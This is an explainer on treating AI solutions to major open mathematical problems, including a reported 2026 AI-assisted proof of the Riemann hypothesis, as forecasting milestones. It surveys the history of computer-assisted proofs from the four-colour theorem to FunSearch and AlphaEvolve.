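# Solving major open problems as a milestone for forecasting advanced AI

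## What is this milestone, and where did the idea come from?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's language model. For decades, people had imagined that a machine solving such an important problem would show that advanced AI had arrived or was close. The announcement made whether they were right a practical question.

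People who forecast AI often work with milestones, events chosen in advance as signs of how far the technology has come. A win over the world chess champion served as one for forty years. Major open problems are attractive milestones because nobody knows the answers beforehand, so a program that solves one cannot simply have copied the solution, whereas a program that does well on an exam may have seen the questions in its training data. It is less clear what solving an open problem would be a sign of. "Advanced AI" often means artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, but definitions vary, and so do the proposals for using open problems to detect it.

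### Problems, proofs and questions about the future

An open problem is a question that specialists have stated clearly but not yet answered. The Riemann hypothesis was one from 1859 until November 2026. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers grow. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Bernhard Riemann discovered that their pattern depends on what is now called the Riemann zeta function. The function's inputs are points in a plane. The hypothesis says that every point where the function equals zero lies on the vertical line with real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood series at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

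A proof is a chain of steps that leads without a gap from accepted assumptions to a conclusion. For example, any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number, so the sum of two odd numbers is always even. This short argument covers infinitely many cases. Refuting a general claim can take much less, because a single counterexample, a case in which the claim fails, is enough. The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A single zero off the line would likewise have disproved the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof had to rule out every such zero.

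Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians check them by reading. A formal proof is written so that a computer program can check every step. Most recent AI proofs use Lean, a proof-checking language from 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes formalizing as rewriting a proof into code that Lean can verify. In a toy example from slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, proving that 3 is odd requires supplying a number k for which 3 = 2k + 1. Lean rejects the proof if k = 2, because 3 = 2 × 2 + 1 is false, and accepts it if k = 1.

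In Lean, a small component called the kernel does the final check of a proof, so a reader has to trust the kernel but can ignore who or what wrote the proof. The kernel may have bugs, so users also run important proofs through several independently written checkers, hoping they don't all share a bug, as the Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

Even then, a computer can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published a day after the proof appeared, describes four checks that it had passed. The first three concern whether it proves the right theorem, and the last concerns the reasoning. Experts in number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's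 shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, not a weaker one that resembled it. Finally, several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof.

A forecasting question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, and its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. "Will it rain in Paris tomorrow?" is ambiguous if a few drops fall on one side of the city. "Will the Montsouris weather station record at least one millimetre of rain between midnight and midnight?" is much clearer. "Will AI solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2035?" is also ambiguous. The date matches what forecasters still expected a week before the proof, according to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is quoted in *Claude and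 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The criteria would need to specify whether a proof by a mathematician working with an AI counts, who decides that the proof is correct, and whether it must be announced or accepted by the deadline. A milestone becomes a threshold when its rules are clear enough for people to agree whether AI has passed it.

### Three uses of a milestone

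The modest use of a milestone is to measure what AI can do now, which requires no theory about the future. If a system has proved a very hard theorem, we know it can prove at least one, and the main task is to find out how much of the proof came from the system.

Using the proof to predict abilities that have not yet appeared requires assuming that whatever produced it will produce other things too. In the comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test, including the work of improving AI. That may be right, but the proof cannot establish it. The evidence has to come from what else the same systems do, or from what followed when machines passed earlier milestones.

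A milestone can also trigger a decision. People decide beforehand what they will do when the event occurs, so that they don't have to argue about its meaning then. The headline question in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, is whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. The image fits this use well because gas overcame the canaries while miners still had time to leave. A trigger is useless if it comes too late for people to act, even if it is an accurate measurement.

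In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls an informal trigger of this sort. Twenty years earlier, he writes, people sceptical that AI would take over the world said there would be plenty of warning. AI agents would break out of containment, and AIs would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. "*That* will be the time to panic!" he recalls them saying. Aaronson wrote this in September 2026, after OpenAI had published a solution to one of the seven. He also complained of people who respond to each new result by naming a harder one that would really change their minds.

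The complaint is fair, though the old trigger was never a good one. It was talk among colleagues, as one of them remembers it, and when the event came, no one had planned any response beyond panic.

### The main proposals

AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known early forecast in a lecture that they wrote together and Simon delivered in 1957. The journal *Operations Research* published it at the start of 1958, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages. They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They also predicted that, in the same ten years, a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The fuller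 wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote also allows for theories in the form of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

Simon and Newell's reasons had little to do with mathematics itself. Their audience worked in operations research and used computers on well-structured problems, which can be put into numbers and solved by a known method, but most of the important decisions in an organization are not like that. In their example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy is searching for words. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but guarantee nothing, and Simon and Newell believed that they had begun to program computers to do the same. Their main example was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with J. C. Shaw to search for proofs of theorems. They noted that it found proofs rather than merely verifying them,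 which a simple algorithm could do. They also warned that there were very few successful examples of heuristic programs so far.

Simon and Newell held that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that these machines would come to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. A new theorem would therefore have been one example from that wider range. This is a strong form of using a milestone to make predictions. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein relate, he wrote in 1958 that it was "irresponsible" to apply words such as "think" and "learn" to machines without carefully stating what they meant, but Simon and Newell kept to their position.

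Bellman's objection to "think" also applies to "important". The forecast had a deadline but no test of importance, so people can still disagree about when it came true. The chess forecast did have a test, and it came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Newell, Shaw and Simon also tried to publish a short article with the Logic Theorist as a co-author. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, an essay on the Swarthmore College website, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* would not print a paper co-written by a machine.

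On January 26, 1984, the foundation of the computer scientist Edward Fredkin announced a $100,000 prize for the first computer to make a major mathematical discovery. AIList Digest (1984), an electronic newsletter for AI researchers, carried the notice. The winning entry had to be a mathematical work "of distinction", and a program had to have found "some of the pivotal ideas" in it automatically. Those ideas could not be implicit in the program at the start, so a programmer could not simply build in the answer. Woody Bledsoe of the University of Texas at Austin headed a committee of twelve mathematicians and computer scientists that was to draw up detailed rules.

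The American Mathematical Society (AMS) took over the foundation's awards for automatic theorem proving in the mid-1980s. AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* gives the terms of the top award, which it calls the Leibniz Prize and which is apparently the same as the foundation's. The award required the proof of a "substantial" theorem, with the computer playing a major role. The result had to be good enough to compete for one of the society's established prizes or even a Fields Medal. The proof had to be at least as sophisticated as the proofs of certain classical theorems, such as the fundamental theorem of algebra, were when they first appeared. The computer's part could not be "mere auxiliary", though the rules described this as "difficult to define precisely". Contributions that would qualify included new techniques, original definitions, interesting intermediate results, a prospect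 of wider application, and others that no one could yet foresee.

Nobody appears to have won the Leibniz Prize. The AMS names no winner for it, and the funding has since ended. The winners it names for the two lesser awards had all worked on theorem-proving programs or on the theory behind them. One was Bledsoe, who received the prize for foundational work in 1991.

Fredkin's prize required only some of the pivotal ideas to come from the program, so a mathematician and a computer could have won it together. Its backers claimed less about what success would mean than Simon and Newell had. Bledsoe hoped that the prize would encourage the use of computers in mathematical research and, in the long run, benefit all of science; the announcement did not mention machines that match the human mind. The open-ended wording was workable because a committee would apply it. A forecaster who used the same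 wording for a question would have to predict how judges would interpret it as well as how far the machines would progress.

Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist, moved the idea from mathematics to the natural sciences. In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond* (2016), Kitano proposed building an AI system that could make major discoveries in biomedical science worthy of a Nobel Prize. Kitano argued that human cognitive limits keep scientific discovery at the level of a cottage industry. Kitano's *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021) widened the proposal and gave it a name, calling for AI scientists that carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050.

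The challenge has two parts. The system must do research with a high degree of autonomy and make discoveries at scale. It must also choose its own topics strategically and explain to others the value, methods and social implications of its findings. A machine that answered one famous question posed by people would not fully satisfy either part, and Kitano says that one discovery is not enough. The prize symbolizes the level of work he has in mind. He wants a continuous flow of discoveries and a form of science that does not depend on human intuition about which hypotheses are worth testing. The machine would generate and check as many hypotheses as it could, important or not, in the expectation that some would lead to major results.

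One obvious objection to Kitano's plan is that it is hopelessly inefficient, and that science depends above all on asking the right question. Kitano replies that early AI researchers widely believed brute force would fail at chess and that heuristics were essential, yet massive computation and machine learning succeeded in the end. He grants that science is harder, because the space of hypotheses has no clear boundary, scientific descriptions are often inaccurate, and testing an idea may take a costly experiment. The history of chess gives his plan some support, but it also counts against the inference that Simon and Newell drew. They expected a machine to master chess with the same heuristic methods that would serve an executive. Instead, a machine succeeded by searching on an enormous scale, and general ability did not follow. Reaching a milestone is weak evidence of other abilities if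 the machine does it by a method the milestone's proposers did not have in mind.

The "Turing" in the name refers to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge cannot tell it from a person. Kitano's slides on the website of the US National Academies apply this literally, requiring the Nobel Committee to give the prize to an AI system without noticing that it is one. The 2021 article has a looser rule, under which the challenge is "practically achieved" once the committee has been alerted to possible confusion about who, or what, a candidate is. Kitano thinks such confusion is quite possible and points to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although no one had met its author. The version in the slides would be an odd resolution criterion, because an AI that made a great discovery openly would fail it. The proof of the Riemann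 hypothesis was open in this way, since Alpöge credited Claude from the first day.

Kitano expects success to produce an expensive and highly competitive research instrument, not a replacement for scientists. "The robots aren't going to take over," he says in *When robots become researchers*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. He also expects international rules to stop people from using the instrument to discover something extremely harmful.

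### Three conditions

For all their differences, the proposals share three conditions.

The discovery has to be new and the AI's own. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, list ten criteria for an agent that discovers mathematics autonomously. Under their criteria, the agent only has to go beyond what it knew at the start, even if people already knew the result. That standard is sensible for studying how discovery works but too weak for a milestone, because an outsider can seldom be sure what a system had already absorbed. A discovery is the AI's own to the extent that the AI worked autonomously, meaning that the ideas and decisions behind the result came from it and not from people. Fredkin's terms required some autonomy, and Kitano's require nearly complete autonomy. Barkeshli and colleagues also want the agent to propose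 its own theorems and definitions and to pick out the few that are interesting, which goes well beyond solving a problem that someone else has posed.

The problem has to be major because new truths are very easy to produce. Barkeshli and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. Joining k true statements in pairs with "and", then repeatedly doing the same with the results, makes the number of statements grow roughly as k, k², k⁴, k⁸. Ten truths become about a hundred million after three rounds, and none of them is interesting. People therefore have to judge which problems are important, and that judgement is most useful if they make it before they know which problems the machines will solve.

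The result also has to be confirmed. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Yates pointed out that the proof had been claimed but not yet accepted, and that experts still had to examine what the Lean code proved. In this case that took a day. Software like Lean's kernel can't check a claim about cells or materials, and other laboratories may need years to confirm one.

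## What did computers contribute to open mathematical problems before 2025?

Computers had helped settle open problems for half a century before Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. Each time, some mathematicians doubted that the result was significant, for much the same reasons. They said that the machine had only searched, that people had set up the search, that the problem was obscure, or that nobody understood the answer. Anyone using open problems as a milestone has to know which of these objections are good, and people should be able to state a good objection before the machine succeeds.

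### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of English counties and asked whether four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but eleven years later Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. By 1968 mathematicians had proved that four colours are enough only for maps of up to 40 countries (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*).

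The eventual proof kept Kempe's plan, which was to assume that some maps need five colours and look for a contradiction in the smallest of them. A cluster of countries is "reducible" if a four-colouring of the rest of the map always extends to the cluster, perhaps after swapping colours. The smallest five-colour map cannot contain a reducible cluster, because four colours would suffice for the smaller map without it, and that colouring would extend to the whole map. A set of clusters is "unavoidable" if every map contains at least one. An unavoidable set in which every cluster is reducible therefore proves the theorem.

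Testing one cluster is routine but long. George Birkhoff showed in 1913 that a group of four pentagons is reducible. The ring of six countries around it can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the pentagons, and colour swaps turn the other fifteen into ones that do. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 such colourings to check.

Heinrich Heesch invented a method called discharging to show that a set of clusters is unavoidable. It gives each country with k sides a charge of 6 − k, and the charges add up to 12 on any map where three countries meet at every corner. The mathematician assumes that such a map contains no cluster from the set, then moves charge between neighbours by fixed rules. If every country ends with a charge of zero or less, the total cannot be 12, so the assumption was false.

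Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois completed the proof of the four colour theorem in 1976. They worked out 487 discharging rules and applied them by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries. The computer tested about 2,000 clusters for reducibility, which took about 1,200 hours. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) holds that the machine applied ordinary human methods in mechanized form, and this division of labour supports that view. However, Appel and Haken had earlier spent months running trial versions of the discharging procedure on the computer, and they recalled that it combined the tricks they had given it into strategies "far more clever" than those they would have tried. They did the final version by hand because rewriting the program would have been too much work.

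Haken presented the proof in Toronto that August to polite applause. The head of one mathematics department would not let Haken and Appel meet his graduate students because, he said, they had settled the problem by "totally inappropriate means" and no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof. Appel said that at a talk in Berkeley, people over forty could not believe a proof by computer, while people under forty could not believe one that relied on 700 pages of hand calculation.

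In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem differed in kind from earlier proofs. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. A traditional proof convinces people, can be formalized, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it. Nobody could go through the computer's part of this proof in a lifetime, so readers must trust the machine. Their trust rests on evidence about hardware and software, much as trust in a laboratory instrument does. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew from experience and not by reasoning alone, and that the concept of proof had to change to include experiments.

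Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A proof that one reader cannot follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and worries about mistakes concern whether it is correct. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that long calculations by hand also depend on experience. Secco and Pereira add that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the whole at a glance. I find this the most useful reply, because it later became possible to do one without the other.

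The part of the proof that people had done was the weakest, and checking every step took more computing. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) notes that apparently no one ever made a full independent check of the 487 rules. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), Morris Hirsch reports that by 1981 an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, had checked about 40 percent of 400 key pages and corrected 15 errors. In 1994 Neil Robertson and three colleagues spent a week on the details, gave up, and made their own proof along the same lines. It needed 633 clusters and 32 rules, and a computer handled both halves.

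The computer code also deserved some suspicion. Georges Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof* (2008) that running a program repeatedly on the same input provides little assurance, because the usual cause of "computer" error is the programmer. In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy had already proposed proving that the program itself was correct. Gonthier used the proof checker Coq to prove that the testing program never labels a cluster reducible when it is not. He then worried that he might have stated this property wrongly, so he formalized the entire theorem, finishing in 2005.

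That settled whether the four color theorem is true, but it did not address the complaint, made for example by Cohen and Miller in *On the Four Color Problem* (1987), that the proof fails to explain why the answer is four. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy had always been about this lack of explanation and had little to do with doubts about correctness.

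### Programs that made conjectures

Also in 1976, Douglas Lenat completed AM, a program meant to discover mathematics, with no open problem as its target. It began with simple ideas about sets and lists and used rules of thumb to define new concepts, examine examples and guess at patterns. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) retraces how AM reached its best results. One rule was to name the overlap between two concepts when some but not all examples of one also belonged to the other. AM found that some ways of factorizing a number are pairs, examined the numbers that factorize only in this way, and so arrived at the primes. Another rule was to restrict operations to interesting special cases. AM restricted addition to primes, found that the sums were the even numbers, and proposed a form of Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and states that every even number above 2 is the sum of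 two primes.

AM's results were already known to mathematicians, and AM proved none of them. Lenat also contributed more than the output suggests. AM got from lists to numbers by replacing every element of a list with the same symbol, which made any two lists of equal length identical. Lenat saw that these uniform lists behaved like whole numbers and named them "Numbers". Haase points out that the rule behind this step could not work on its own results, so AM used it only once.

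In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program of that name as an example of a wider fault in AI research, that of building impressive-looking systems without clearly stating the theory they embodied. They wrote that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. The objection was sound, and it was unusual because it concerned what other researchers could learn from the program rather than the value of its discoveries. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University later said that AM's behaviour was a success but its method was a failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain why it worked and why it stopped.

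Anyone who expected original theorems to follow soon after Lenat's program AM rediscovered prime numbers in 1976 would have been badly wrong. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* traced AM's limits to its inability to find powerful new rules of thumb for the fields it opened up. Haase concludes from Lenat's later work that a discovery program succeeds only when the form of its expressions matches their meaning so closely that a small change to an expression yields another meaningful idea. On this account, some of AM's apparent insight came from the notation Lenat had chosen.

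Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston began in the 1980s, produced new mathematical conjectures but not proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues list it with AM among the famous early discovery systems. The program stored a collection of graphs (networks of points joined by lines), calculated numerical properties of each, and proposed inequalities between the properties. It discarded any inequality that a stored graph violated. A later rule kept a conjecture only if, for at least one stored graph, it gave a tighter bound than every conjecture already on the list.

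Graffiti conjectured that the average distance between points in a connected graph never exceeds the graph's independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. For example, four points joined in a row have an average distance of about 1.67 and an independence number of 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture for all connected graphs in 1988. Fajtlowicz circulated Graffiti's conjectures among mathematicians, including Paul Erdős, who worked on some of them. People chose the graph properties, judged which conjectures were worth their time and supplied the proofs. Graffiti shows that a program can produce good conjectures without being able to prove them, which is a problem for milestones that treat discovery as a single ability.

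### The Robbins conjecture

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write + for "or" and n for "not". Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter. The other is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Every Boolean algebra satisfies all three, but nobody knew whether anything else did. Neither Robbins nor Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, could settle the question, and Tarski passed it on to students and visitors.

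William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins problem in October 1996 with EQP, a general program for reasoning about equations. EQP derives new equations by substituting one into another and simplifying the results, and it has built-in rules for reordering and regrouping terms. Steve Winker had already shown that it would be enough to prove that there are two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). McCune chose the settings, including a limit on the length of equations, and started several searches. The successful one ran for about eight days and used about 30 megabytes of memory.

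Nobody had given EQP an outline of the proof. The derivation it found was short enough for people to check by hand, although the purpose of the intermediate formulas was unclear. Mathematicians later published versions that are easier to read. Tymoczko's objection therefore does not apply here. The complaint that the problem was obscure is more reasonable, since the answer mattered mainly to logicians and to researchers who used the problem to test their programs.

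### Kepler and the exhausted referees

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74 percent. László Fejes Tóth showed in the 1950s how to reduce the claim to a finite but enormous calculation, and later suggested that a computer might do it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales found a way to score the arrangement of spheres around any one sphere, so that a denser packing would have to include an arrangement scoring above a certain limit. The computer checked about 5,000 candidate arrangements by solving around 100,000 optimization problems. The submission contained about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

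The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. In 2003, after more than four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify the calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005. The magazine *Science* described a pattern of "megaproofs", some of them heavily dependent on computers, that solved famous problems but left "a miasma of doubt".

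Hales had by then started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof of the whole argument. A large team finished it in 2014. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, quotes Hales as saying, "This technology cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process." The referees had been right to say that they could not check everything, and the formal proof removed that difficulty. But Flyspeck did not increase the computer's role in the discovery. Hales had conceived the strategy, and Gamburd notes that one person could explain it to another.

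### Two hundred terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 for an answer to whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

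There are 2 to the power of 7,825 colourings, too many to try one by one, so Heule and colleagues translated the problem into logic. Each number becomes a statement that is true if the number is red. Each triple adds two conditions, that at least one of its three statements is true and that at least one is false. The question is then whether any assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. The team wrote rules for splitting this question into about a million smaller problems. A solver, a general program for such logical puzzles, showed in about two days on a supercomputer that none of them has a solution.

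The record of the solver's reasoning took up almost 200 terabytes. A separate program checked it, and no person has read it. Gamburd calls it "a pure certificate" and traces the remaining question of who checks the checker to older worries about computer proofs. Other researchers have since verified the result with a checker that had itself been proved correct, which leaves little reason for that worry. Nobody knows what is special about 7,825, and there may be no explanation beyond a great many separate cases happening to come out the same way.

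### FunSearch

None of these programs learned from data. But FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in December 2023, used a language model trained on computer code. The model writes programs that construct possible answers instead of trying to answer the mathematical question directly. FunSearch works in the following loop.

1. People write an evaluator, a program that scores any proposed answer, and a skeleton program with one crucial function for the model to improve.
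2. The system picks a few high-scoring versions of that function from a database and puts them in the model's prompt, in order of score.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. The evaluator runs it and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
5. Valid versions go into the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

The database keeps several separate populations of programs so that one early success does not crowd out other approaches. Periodically, the system deletes the weaker half and restarts those populations from the best programs in the others. A search could use about a million samples from the model.

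The best-known result concerns cap sets. The points in this problem have n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large it can be. With two coordinates there are 9 points, and the largest cap set has 4. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

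The function being improved gave each point a priority. The skeleton went through the points from highest priority to lowest and added each one to the set unless it completed a line. Only a few of about 140 runs reached 512, but one was enough because a computer can quickly confirm that a set contains no line.

The team also improved the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of coordinates, n, increases. If their size grows roughly like c to the power of n, FunSearch raised the known lower bound on c from 2.2180 to 2.2202. Partway through the search, people read one of the winning programs, noticed a symmetry in what it built, and told the system to look only for sets with that symmetry. The problem was prominent, and Terence Tao had once called it perhaps his favourite open question. But the advance was modest, and with the best upper bound at about 2.756, the main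 question stayed wide open.

The researchers wrote that FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that shows partial progress, and a skeleton that isolates the part to improve. Proof search usually lacks such a score, because most failed proofs give little indication of how close they came.

### Which objections were sound?

The field's founders planned for machines to work by search. Gamburd quotes the logician Hao Wang, who in 1960 set his colleagues the challenge of "buying originality with plodding". EQP proved a new theorem, even though it only searched. But its reliance on search is a good reason not to expect much else from it, since eight days of substitution gave it no ability to solve problems about spheres or do work outside mathematics.

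People set up the search in every case, and that objection is strongest where they also supplied the main idea. Appel and Haken took the main idea of their four-colour proof from Heesch, and Hales devised his own. People gave EQP a useful target but no plan for reaching it. They gave FunSearch a program skeleton and a scoring function, and its language model wrote the critical part of the program. Another strength of the objection is that it was stated in advance, in the Fredkin prize's test of pivotal ideas. The four-colour proof would probably have failed that test, while EQP's Robbins proof might have passed.

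Standards shifted most clearly on whether a problem was obscure. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes the judgement that more mathematicians had probably worked on the four-colour problem than on any other. Two years before the proof, the graph theorist Bill Tutte called people who used its approach real optimists because he thought it would not work; he did not suggest that success would be unimportant. Yet in 1978 Haken himself told a congress that he could "perfectly live without knowing this", and Cohen and Miller later remarked that the problem had few applications. The charge of obscurity is fairer for the Robbins and Pythagorean problems, since neither had attracted much attention before a computer solved it.

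The objection that nobody can follow a computer-aided proof predates the proof of the four-colour theorem. Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote in 1970, about a calculation of his own, that no exposition of a computer-aided proof could let a patient reader verify it, and that it seemed right to describe such work as one would an experiment. Mathematicians did not apply this standard evenly. The 1968 proof for maps of 40 countries had so many special cases that the details were left in a library at Yale, and the classification of finite simple groups fills some 10,000 journal pages that no single person has read. Erdős was more relaxed about computer proofs, writing in 1991 that "beggars cannot be choosers", though he would have been happier with a proof that needed no computer.

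### Did any of them fulfil the 1958 forecast?

None of these results came within the ten years Simon and Newell predicted. The four-colour and Kepler theorems were important enough for their prediction, but people discovered those proofs and computers completed them. The Pythagorean result is new, and the solver did find the refutation, but it is hard to call the theorem important.

The Robbins proof is the best candidate for fulfilling the forecast. The proof was new, and a program, EQP, found it after good mathematicians had failed to for sixty years. Anyone who accepts it as important can say the forecast was fulfilled in 1996, a year before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. That reading takes "discover and prove" to mean finding the proof of a statement that a person had proposed. If the program must also propose the statement, EQP's proof does not qualify. Graffiti does not qualify either, because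 it proposed statements but could not prove them. FunSearch's cap set arguably meets the stricter reading, because the program produced both the number 512 and the set that proves it possible, but a better bound in eight dimensions is a small theorem.

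## Which major mathematical problems has AI solved since 2025?

At the end of 2023, FunSearch improved a bound on cap sets but left the main question open. In May 2026 a language model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture, and six months later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Models improved greatly over this period, and people also found new ways to use them. They ran score-guided searches, typed a single question into a chatbot, set thousands of agents to work at once, or spent weeks exchanging ideas with a model. These differences matter because the old objections to computer proofs were mostly about method.

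### Constructions with a score

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. In both systems, a language model rewrote programs and an evaluator scored them, but AlphaEvolve could revise a whole program instead of one function, and it needed thousands of samples from the model where FunSearch might need a million. DeepMind's researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

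AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications of single numbers when the entries are complex numbers. The obvious method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve also improved a result on how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In ordinary three-dimensional space, the maximum is 12. In eleven dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

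A computer can immediately check and score both answers, as it could with FunSearch's cap set. Neither answer settled a famous question. The next results were arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, produced by general-purpose models that had no score to optimize. In less than a year, these results overturned the view, reasonable in 2025, that AI would contribute to mathematics mainly where somebody could write an evaluator.

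### One question to a chatbot

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, keeps a list called FrontierMath: Open Problems of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first solution came in early 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got one from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The problem was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson about how large certain hypergraphs can be. A hypergraph is a network in which one connection may join more than two points. Brian had put the problem in the list's "Moderately Interesting" category and judged in advance that a solution would be publishable in a standard speciality journal.

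Epoch AI put the problem to several models in its own standard setup, and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time. Since three companies' models could solve it, the problem was probably within easy reach for models of that generation. The test also counters a reader's later comment under the announcement that people had merely hunted for a prompt that worked. The reader compared the announced result to the apparent arithmetic of Clever Hans, a horse that was following its questioner's body language.

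In April, Price obtained a better result with a single prompt to the same model. He was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The problem is number 1196 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's questions. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. Erdős gave each such set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved in 2022 that the set of all primes has the highest score, about 1.64. Sets that contain only large numbers score less, and Erdős conjectured that their maximum score approaches 1 as the numbers grow. Lichtman had also tried to prove this but got stuck.

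Terence Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with the same standard sequence of moves. GPT-5.4 Pro instead started with a formula that was well known in neighbouring fields but that nobody had applied to this kind of question. Its write-up was poor, and experts had to work out what it meant. Tao and Lichtman then shortened the proof and saw further uses for the idea. Tao thought the problem had perhaps been easier than people expected and that specialists had had a mental block, which makes the result weaker evidence that AI can solve difficult problems. It is still a stronger sign of originality than the earlier cases, since EQP's derivation of the Robbins theorem gave mathematicians no method to reuse.

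### The unit distance conjecture

The problem is to place n dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one inch apart. Nine dots spaced an inch apart in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12. A large square grid gives nearly 2n pairs, because most dots have four neighbours one inch away and each pair involves two dots.

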